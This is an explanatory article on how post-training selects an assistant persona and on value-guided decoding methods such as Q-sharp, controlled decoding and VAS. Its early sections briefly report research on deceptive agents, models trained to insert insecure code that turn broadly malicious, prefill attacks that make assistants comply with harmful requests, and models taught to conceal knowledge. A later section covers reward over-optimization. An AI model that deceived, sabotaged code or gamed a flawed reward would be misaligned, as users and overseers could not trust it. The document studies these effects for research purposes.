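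*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) leaves open whether a trained model is a predictor or a deceptive agent. It distinguishes this question from simulation risk, the danger that an honest predictor will predict the output of a malign superintelligent AI. This risk increases when the model is asked for less likely outputs. A deceptive agent and an honest predictor might write the same dangerous text, but the danger would come from the network's own goals only in the agent's case.

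### How post-training selects a persona

Developers turn pretrained models into assistants through further training, called post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes Anthropic's account of this process, in which pretraining teaches the network to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper predicts that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response.

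This helps explain why training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader change doesn't appear.

Studies of models' internals also suggest that post-training reuses representations learned in pretraining. Anthropic has found patterns of activity, called persona vectors, that control a model's character traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can detect emotion in the internal states of pretrained models as accurately as in those of their instruction-tuned versions. These results show that the materials for a persona exist before post-training, but they don't show that the pretrained model has the Assistant's values.

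The two-author example shows what selection could do to a Q-function. Suppose that post-training only raises the prior weight on author A from 50% to 99%. The model then opens with "good" 89% of the time, close to A's own 90%. But if someone else starts the text with three "bad"s, the weight on A falls to 12% and the probability of "good" falls to 20%, while A would still write "good" 90% of the time. Marks and colleagues describe a similar weakness in real assistants, which often comply with a harmful request if a user can make the response begin with words of agreement.

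However, real post-training may change how the selected character writes as well as how likely it is to appear. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models tuned on human feedback became worse at predicting arbitrary documents. The models' responses to the same prompt also tended to share certain stretches of text, which may help keep long answers coherent.

### Do the values belong to the assistant?

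The case for attributing values is stronger for the trained assistant than for the pretrained model, because post-training rewards some behaviors over others. The resulting preferences also show up in new situations. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, a type of task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

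Across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, the post-trained model systematically favored the outcome it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from usually gave each side a probability of about 50%. A fair coin has no such bias, so post-training had added a preference that wasn't simply an accurate prediction.

It is less clear whose preference this was, because the model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. They think there isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

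In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured preferences between whole tasks instead of tokens. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a utility for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the network's internal activity. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and calculated utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they also added the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. As they varied the direction's strength, the probability of choosing the first task moved from about 0.01 to 0.99.

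This test could have failed, whereas a softmax can always be inverted, and the intervention shows that the measured direction affects choices. The results also depend on the active persona. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe trained on the Assistant still predicted the evil character's utilities (correlation 0.24), and steering with it changed that character's choices too. Gilg and colleagues conclude that personas share some of the machinery for preferences, but they found no clear sign of a common set of preferences behind them all. This is evidence against one hidden agent, although it covers only the personas they tested.

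Even if the Assistant has preferences between tasks, its token-level Q-function reflects much besides those preferences. Suppose a developer tunes the original two-author model with a reward of 1 for each "good" and a KL penalty with β = 1. After an opening "bad", the tuned model still writes "bad" 63% of the time, because the original model's inference about the author outweighs the new reward. The tuned model's Q-value is 0.52 higher for "bad" than for "good", even though the reward is 1 higher for "good".

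The logits reflect more than the Assistant's values. The log-ratio between the tuned and original models recovers the developer's reward in this example, but it leaves out any values that the selected persona already had. If the pretrained model's helpful characters already avoided cruelty, post-training might not need to change the probability of cruel responses, and the log-ratio would then show no aversion to cruelty.

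Some behavior may not express any persona's values. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Its implicit reward would favor "I don't know" over the correct answer. The concealment would come from the rule for switching between personas, since Bob would be telling the truth and Alice wouldn't be answering.

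## Adding learned token values to a language model's logits

Post-training gives a model new preferences by changing its weights. Value-guided decoding instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds a number to each token's logit as the model generates text. The number estimates the future reward from choosing that token. The developer chooses the source of the reward, such as a program that checks math answers, so it is clear whose preferences the added numbers describe.

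### Tilted sampling

The rule for combining values with logits follows from the KL-penalized problem. When we first solved that problem, we counted β log π_ref as part of the reward. If we keep that term separate, Q contains only the reward for a token and the soft value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

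V(s) is the same for every token in a state, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β). To sample from it, we add Q(s,a)/β to the reference model's logit for each token and apply the softmax. This is called tilted sampling because the exponential shifts the reference model's probabilities toward tokens with higher Q-values.

Over a complete text, the intermediate soft values cancel as before. Sampling one token at a time therefore solves the KL-penalized problem exactly if Q is the soft-optimal value at every step.

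Finding Q seems to require working backward from the end of every possible text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use a known result that avoids this. Each token fully determines the next state, so we can substitute the equation for V into itself until the text ends, which gives

Q(s,a) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β)]

Here R is the total reward from this token onward when the reference model generates everything after the token. The soft-optimal value depends only on the distribution of R over these continuations, so we can estimate it without knowing the optimal policy.

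### Soft values and expected rewards

A simpler choice is the average of R itself, the reward that the reference model would go on to earn. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the reference model is equally likely to write x or y. After x, it earns 1 or 0 with even odds, depending on what it writes next. After y, it always earns 0.5. The table shows three numbers that we could add to the logits, after dividing them by β:

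| Number used | For x | For y | Resulting probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward under the reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft value | 0.717 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Best reachable reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 |

The expected rewards are equal, so adding them to the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the guided model won't continue like the reference model. After x, it has a 0.881 probability of choosing the continuation with reward 1, so its average reward is 0.881. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.164 for departing from the reference model leaves 0.717. The best reachable reward overstates the value of x because it ignores this penalty.

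When β is large, the soft value exceeds the expected reward by roughly the variance of R divided by 2β. The two are equal when the reward after a token is certain, and the difference grows as outcomes become more varied or the KL penalty gets weaker.

Zhou and colleagues give an example where guidance by expected reward and guidance by soft values lead to very different rewards. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the other, the reference model gets 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, a model guided by expected reward takes the first branch and gets 0.1, while a model guided by soft values takes the second and gets 1, because it can then pick the rare good continuation.

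They also use this example to argue that expected values can take a model further from its reference, but their calculation counts only the first choice. After that choice, the soft-optimal policy must take a path that the reference model takes 5% of the time, which adds log 20, or 3.0, to its KL divergence. If the reference model is equally likely to enter either branch, the soft-optimal policy's total divergence is 3.7, compared with 0.7 for the policy that uses expected values. In general, no policy with the same divergence can have a higher expected reward than the soft-optimal one.

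Expected values can also change the odds between tokens too much. For example, suppose β = 0.1, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model succeeds 90% of the time after one token and 10% of the time after another. Adding soft values multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by 9, the ratio of the success rates, while adding expected values multiplies them by exp(0.8/0.1), or 2,981.

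Several methods nevertheless use expected values. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that doing so is optimal for an objective that counts the KL divergence of only the next token and assumes that the reference model writes the rest of the response. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for complete responses. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) claim in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that the same rule solves the problem for complete responses. The example with x and y is a counterexample, because its best policy favors x whenever the model may depart from its reference at all.

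### Learning values from finished texts

Yang and Klein introduced FUDGE in 2021, before these methods. To produce text with a certain property, FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will have that property. A classifier makes the estimate from the text so far. Mudgal and colleagues describe FUDGE as an application of Bayes' rule.

FUDGE's multiplier corresponds to a soft value for a particular reward. Let β be 1, and let the reward R for a finished text be the log of the probability that the text has the property. Then exp(R) is that probability, and its average over the reference model's continuations is the probability that FUDGE estimates. FUDGE's rule is exact if the classifier is accurate about those continuations.

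Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) works with any numerical reward. It trains a network called a prefix scorer to predict the final reward from a partial response. One version samples responses from the reference model and trains the scorer to predict each response's final reward from every partial response leading up to it. Because training minimizes squared error, the scorer learns the average reward over the reference model's completions of a partial response.

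The other version, CD-Q, fits each prediction to the average of the network's own predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Only predictions for finished responses use the reward directly. CD-Q can learn from text that the reference model didn't write, but it needs that model's probabilities during training. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than the first version's.

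Han and colleagues developed value-augmented sampling (VAS) at about the same time. It also learns expected rewards from the reference model's responses. Its value network scores one text at a time, so scoring every possible next token would take tens of thousands of evaluations. VAS therefore scores only the most likely tokens under the reference model, typically 20, and gives every other token the average of the scored tokens' values.

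A network could score all the tokens in one pass, but Han and colleagues had trouble training one. Zhou and colleagues trained one that reached 81.4% accuracy on their validation set of grade-school math problems, compared with 82.3% for a network that scored one candidate at a time.

To get soft values, Q♯ has to estimate the average of exp(R/β). With β = 0.1, this quantity is 22,026 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a few successes would dominate the squared error. Q♯ instead learns the probability of each possible reward. If answers are simply right or wrong, it needs only the chance of success p, and the soft value is

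Q = β log(1 − p + p × exp(1/β))

For other rewards, it can learn a histogram. These probabilities don't depend on β, so a developer can change β after training and calculate new soft values from the same network. Soft values learned for one β don't allow this. In the example with x and y, reusing the values for β = 0.5 at β = 0.25 gives x a probability of 0.704 instead of the correct 0.790.

Expected values are easier to combine when there are several rewards. The expected total of two rewards is the sum of their expected values, so Han and colleagues can train a value network for each reward and combine them with any weights when the model is in use. Soft values don't add up like this. Suppose half the continuations of a text are correct but rude and the other half are polite but wrong, with a reward of 1 for correctness and 1 for politeness. Every continuation earns a total of 1, so the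 soft value of the total is 1. With β = 0.5, the soft value of each separate reward is 0.717, and the two sum to 1.434. This sum is too high, as though the text could easily lead to an answer that is both correct and polite.

### Learning to improve on a fixed dataset

The methods so far use continuations from the reference model. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, start with a fixed collection of texts and rewards and try to learn the values of better behavior than the collection contains.

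Their method, ILQL, trains Q to predict the reward plus the next state's V. It fits V to the Q-values of tokens in the data, with a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. This pulls V above the average Q-value, toward the highest among tokens that occur in the data. ILQL then adds a multiple of Q − V to the logits of a model trained to imitate the data. Subtracting V doesn't change the probabilities.

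In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the goal is to generate a positive movie review. Most good reviews in the data begin "The movie was" and most bad ones begin "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". The expected reward is therefore higher for "was", although values that account for better choices later can be higher for "wasn't".

ILQL's values have no KL penalty, so they are trained to estimate the best reachable reward in the data instead of the soft value. But the method can handle conversations, where the next state depends on what another person says. The formula with E_ref[exp(R/β)] is wrong in that setting because it treats a lucky reply from the other person as if the model could choose it.

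In one test, a model asked questions about a hidden image and was penalized whenever the answer was "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.57, guidance by expected values −5.91, fine-tuning only on the best dialogues −7.48, and ordinary fine-tuning −10.85. Without the penalty, the human dialogues in the data were close to optimal, and all four methods scored between −5.07 and −5.25. Better values therefore helped most when the data were poor examples of the desired behavior.

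### Borrowing from a tuned model

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning use a small model that is already tuned. They subtract its logits before tuning from its logits after tuning, then add the difference to the logits of a large untuned model with the same vocabulary. This difference equals the small model's log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the state.

If tuning made the small model optimal under a KL penalty, its log-ratio reward for each token equals the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much the token's soft Q-value exceeds the state's soft value. Zhang and colleagues train a model's log-ratios toward estimates of this advantage. Proxy tuning can therefore be read as value-guided decoding that uses the small model's advantages.

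However, the advantages depend on how the small model would continue the text. Suppose the small model has the reward odds from the example with x and y, but the large model follows x with the continuation worth 1 with probability 0.9. Before any adjustment, both models choose x half the time. With β = 0.5, the large model should choose x with probability 0.713, but adding the small model's advantages raises the probability only to 0.607. The transfer is exact only if, in each state, the difference between the two models' soft values is the same for every token.

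A prompt can supply a similar difference without a second model. *PREADD* (2023) subtracts the model's log-probabilities without a prompt from those with it, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds it to the logits without the prompt. A strength of 1 reproduces ordinary prompting, and larger strengths exaggerate the prompt's effect. The difference involves no reward data, so calling it an advantage doesn't show that adding it improves the text.

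In *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), a tuned model generates a complete continuation for each of ten possible next tokens, and a reward model scores each continuation. The method divides each score by a second penalty weight and adds the result to the tuned model's logit for that token. If the tuned model was trained on a different reward, the method can correct for this by reweighting the continuations.

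Unlike expected values under the original model, this approach accounts for good choices later in the text. But it adds values to the logits of a model that tuning has already shifted toward higher reward. In the example with x and y, the tuned model chooses x with probability 0.607 and then earns an average reward of 0.881. Adding the expected rewards to its logits, again with a weight of 0.5, raises the probability of x to 0.768, which is higher than under the best policy for the original penalty.

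Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can be from the original model, but the limit grows with the length of the response. For rewards between 0 and 1 and their experimental settings, it exceeds 2,000 at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so it provides little practical assurance.

### Choosing between longer pieces

Values can also help select whole blocks of text. In block-wise controlled decoding, the reference model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens each. The prefix scorer picks the one with the highest value, and the process repeats from there. If each block were a complete response, this would be best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

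Best-of-n scores only finished responses, so errors in a value network can't affect it. It also stays fairly close to the reference model. Mudgal and colleagues cite an upper bound on its KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.9 for n = 128. They also cite theoretical work showing that best-of-n is almost optimal for the KL-penalized problem. Its weakness is that it must generate n responses to use one.

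In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reduce the waste with a tree search. The model begins several responses, discards the least promising and branches out from the others. They found that ordinary reward models, which learn from complete responses, score partial ones unreliably. The score of a partial response a third of the full length had little correlation with the score of the finished response.

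TreeBoN scores partial responses by a weighted sum of log-ratios from a model tuned with DPO. As with the weighted endogenous reward, the weights stop the soft values from canceling, so the search uses a heuristic score instead of an exact value. With the same computation as best-of-n, TreeBoN won 65% of comparisons on a set of tutoring questions and about 60% on several other sets. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%.

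### Reward against divergence

A method can always raise its reward by moving further from the reference model, so the fairest comparison of rewards is between methods with the same KL divergence from that model.

Mudgal and colleagues made this comparison with a small PaLM 2 model. When the reward was response length, token-by-token guidance achieved a better trade-off than fine-tuning with PPO, DPO or IPO, a variant of DPO. Block-wise CD-Q did better still, and with six candidates per block it produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50.

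Length is easy to predict from a partial response, and results were weaker for harder goals. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance barely improved on fine-tuning. Block-wise guidance helped substantially but didn't match best-of-n. On summaries, block-wise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n. For both best-of-n and block-wise guidance, the reported divergences are upper bounds, so the true trade-offs may be better than the graphs show.

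Guidance can also be combined with fine-tuning. Adding block-wise CD-Q with 8 candidates to a DPO model gave about the same win rate and divergence as CD-Q with 32 candidates on the original model.

Han and colleagues compared VAS with other methods on three qualities of summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. On average, GPT-4 preferred VAS to PPO in 60.1% of comparisons, to FUDGE in 59.7%, and to best-of-128 in 49.1%. On a chat task, VAS beat DPO in 55% of comparisons. PPO was unstable on that task, even after Han and colleagues tried three implementations and more than 20 settings.

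Comparing Q♯ with controlled decoding best isolates the effect of soft values. Zhou and colleagues used both methods to guide two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on math problems. Each cell for a guided model gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, followed by the KL divergence.

| Model and test | Reference model | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | Majority vote of 8 reference samples |
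|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (KL 6.39) | 78.4 (KL 2.65) | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (KL 7.43) | 85.1 (KL 3.67) | 90.5 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (KL 15.27) | 27.1 (KL 7.14) | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (KL 26.8) | 46.7 (KL 8.69) | 57.0 |

Q♯ was only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than controlled decoding, but it stayed much closer to the reference model. This fits the calculation above, in which expected values multiplied the odds by 2,981 instead of 9. As Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance, controlled decoding eventually did worse than the reference model, while Q♯ was less sensitive to the guidance strength. The two methods also differed in their training data and loss, so soft values may not account for the whole difference.

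A majority vote over eight of the unguided model's answers, which takes eight times the sampling, beat both guided models by a wide margin. The Q♯ network was also more useful for choosing among finished answers than for guiding a single one. On GSM8K, using it to pick the best of eight responses from the unguided Llama 3 model raised accuracy from 69.1% to 85.9%. Picking from eight guided responses gave 86.0%, so guidance added almost nothing to this selection.

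The value network can be much smaller than the model it guides. A 1-billion-parameter network raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. These models date from 2024, so the gains may differ for newer ones.

### The cost of each token

Guidance moves some computation from training to inference. A fine-tuned model needs one forward pass per token, while VAS also needs a value estimate for each candidate token. With 20 candidates and a value network as large as the language model, a response takes about 21 times as much computation as an unguided one. Best-of-128 takes at least 128 times as much, which is consistent with Han and colleagues' claim that VAS is at least six times as efficient as best-of-128.

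A smaller value network reduces the computation needed. By the same formula, guiding a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter network takes about four times as much computation as generating an unguided response. In Han and colleagues' test, this smaller network guided the model less well than a 7-billion-parameter one, but GPT-4 still preferred the guided responses to the original model's in 68% of comparisons.

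Estimating values by generating continuations takes far more computation. For a 100-token response, Transfer Q* would generate ten continuations at every step, or almost 50,000 extra tokens. Best-of-n could generate nearly 500 complete responses with that many tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated Transfer Q*'s responses as better than or tied with DPO's in 70% to 77% of comparisons, but they didn't give DPO the same amount of computation. Their version of controlled decoding also lacked a trained prefix scorer because its code was unavailable.

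Delay matters as well as total compute. Best-of-n must finish all n responses before it can show the user any text, while block-wise guidance can show each block as soon as that block is chosen.

Guidance can work without access to a model's weights, which is one reason to accept the overhead. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network and the five most likely next tokens reported by OpenAI's service to guide GPT-3.5 in using a home-search tool. With one example in the prompt, guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%. The user can also change the strength of the guidance for each response, for instance to make answers shorter or more formal.

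### Errors on unfamiliar text

A value network learns from the texts in its training data, but guidance leads the model to write different texts. The softmax can then magnify the network's mistakes. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, and the network mistakenly estimates its value as 1 higher than that of every other token. With β = 0.1, the guided model chooses that token 96% of the time.

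Snell and colleagues had this problem with tokens that were very rare in their data. One remedy is to discard unlikely tokens before adding the values, and limiting VAS to the top candidates has a similar effect. Snell and colleagues preferred to add a small amount of next-token loss when training Q, which lowers the values of tokens missing from the data. Q then partly reflects how common a token is, as well as its reward.

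To collect new training data, Q♯ has the current guided model generate a response up to a random point and the reference model finish it. The reward for the finished response is a valid sample for estimating the soft value at that point, because the soft value depends on the reference model's continuations. A second round of this training raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on the GSM8K validation set and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Further rounds brought no major improvement.

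Zhou and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure approaches the best policy if the network can represent the true reward probabilities. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the vocabulary size. It also contains a term that grows exponentially as β shrinks, unless the soft values are already close to the maximum reward, so the guarantee is weakest for hard problems with strong guidance.

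The values may be inaccurate even on familiar text. Mudgal and colleagues tested whether their prefix scorers could pick the preferred response from pairs of complete responses. Both versions were right about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Decoding that followed these scorers perfectly would therefore still miss some of what the reward model had learned.

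### Over-optimizing the reward

If the reward is flawed, accurate token values lead the model to exploit the flaws. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because earlier work had found clear signs of over-optimization beyond that. Even within this range, optimizing for helpfulness and harmlessness made responses longer. Adding a penalty to keep the length unchanged lowered the win rate, so some of the apparent improvement came with the extra length.

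Han and colleagues observed the same kind of failure in PPO. When they rewarded concise summaries, PPO earned a higher reward than VAS, but GPT-4 judged its summaries worse. VAS might have made the same mistakes if it had reached an equally high reward, so this result doesn't show that value-guided decoding avoids the problem.

Snell and colleagues' results on Reddit comments show that a perfect score can be misleading. They trained one ILQL model on actual upvotes and another on a network's predictions of upvotes, then used that network to score both out of 10. The model trained on actual upvotes scored 9.83, and the one trained on predictions scored 10. A simpler method scored 6.23 when trained on actual upvotes and 10 when trained on predictions. A score of 10 means that the network predicted upvotes for every comment, which doesn't establish that readers would have upvoted them.

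### What values add to the logits

Adding the model's own log-probabilities to its logits, instead of values from a value network, would only sharpen the model, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. Adding exact soft values for the log-probability of the whole response would also only sharpen it, giving the kind of power distribution that Karan and Du sampled from.

In the example with x and y, the reference model gives both tokens the same probability, so no rescaling of their logits can favor x. To find out that x has a higher soft value, we need to know how finished texts score. A learned value network stores that information so the model can use it before finishing the text.

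Zhou and colleagues tested a similar case. The model receives a graph with several paths leading out from a central point and must write the path to a given goal. Next-token training taught it to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to the end, so with five paths it succeeded only a fifth of the time. REINFORCE and RPO, a variant of DPO, failed to correct this, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero.

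Both Q♯ and controlled decoding were almost perfectly accurate on new graphs. Once the model has taken its first step, the outcome is practically certain, so expected rewards and soft values are nearly equal. The reference model could already write each path, and the value network only had to identify the one that led to the goal. Fine-tuning may also be able to add this information, since PPO and DPO learn from external judgments too, but here it was easier to learn it in a separate network than to remove the shortcut from the original one.

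The absolute level of these values also has a meaning, unlike that of a pretrained model's logits, because adding 5 to every prediction would make the value network wrong about the rewards. We can therefore check a value network by having the reference model complete a partial response many times and comparing the rewards with the prediction.

Han and colleagues ran this check with ten completions for each partial response. As they increased the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value network's mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676, and the guided model's average reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411.
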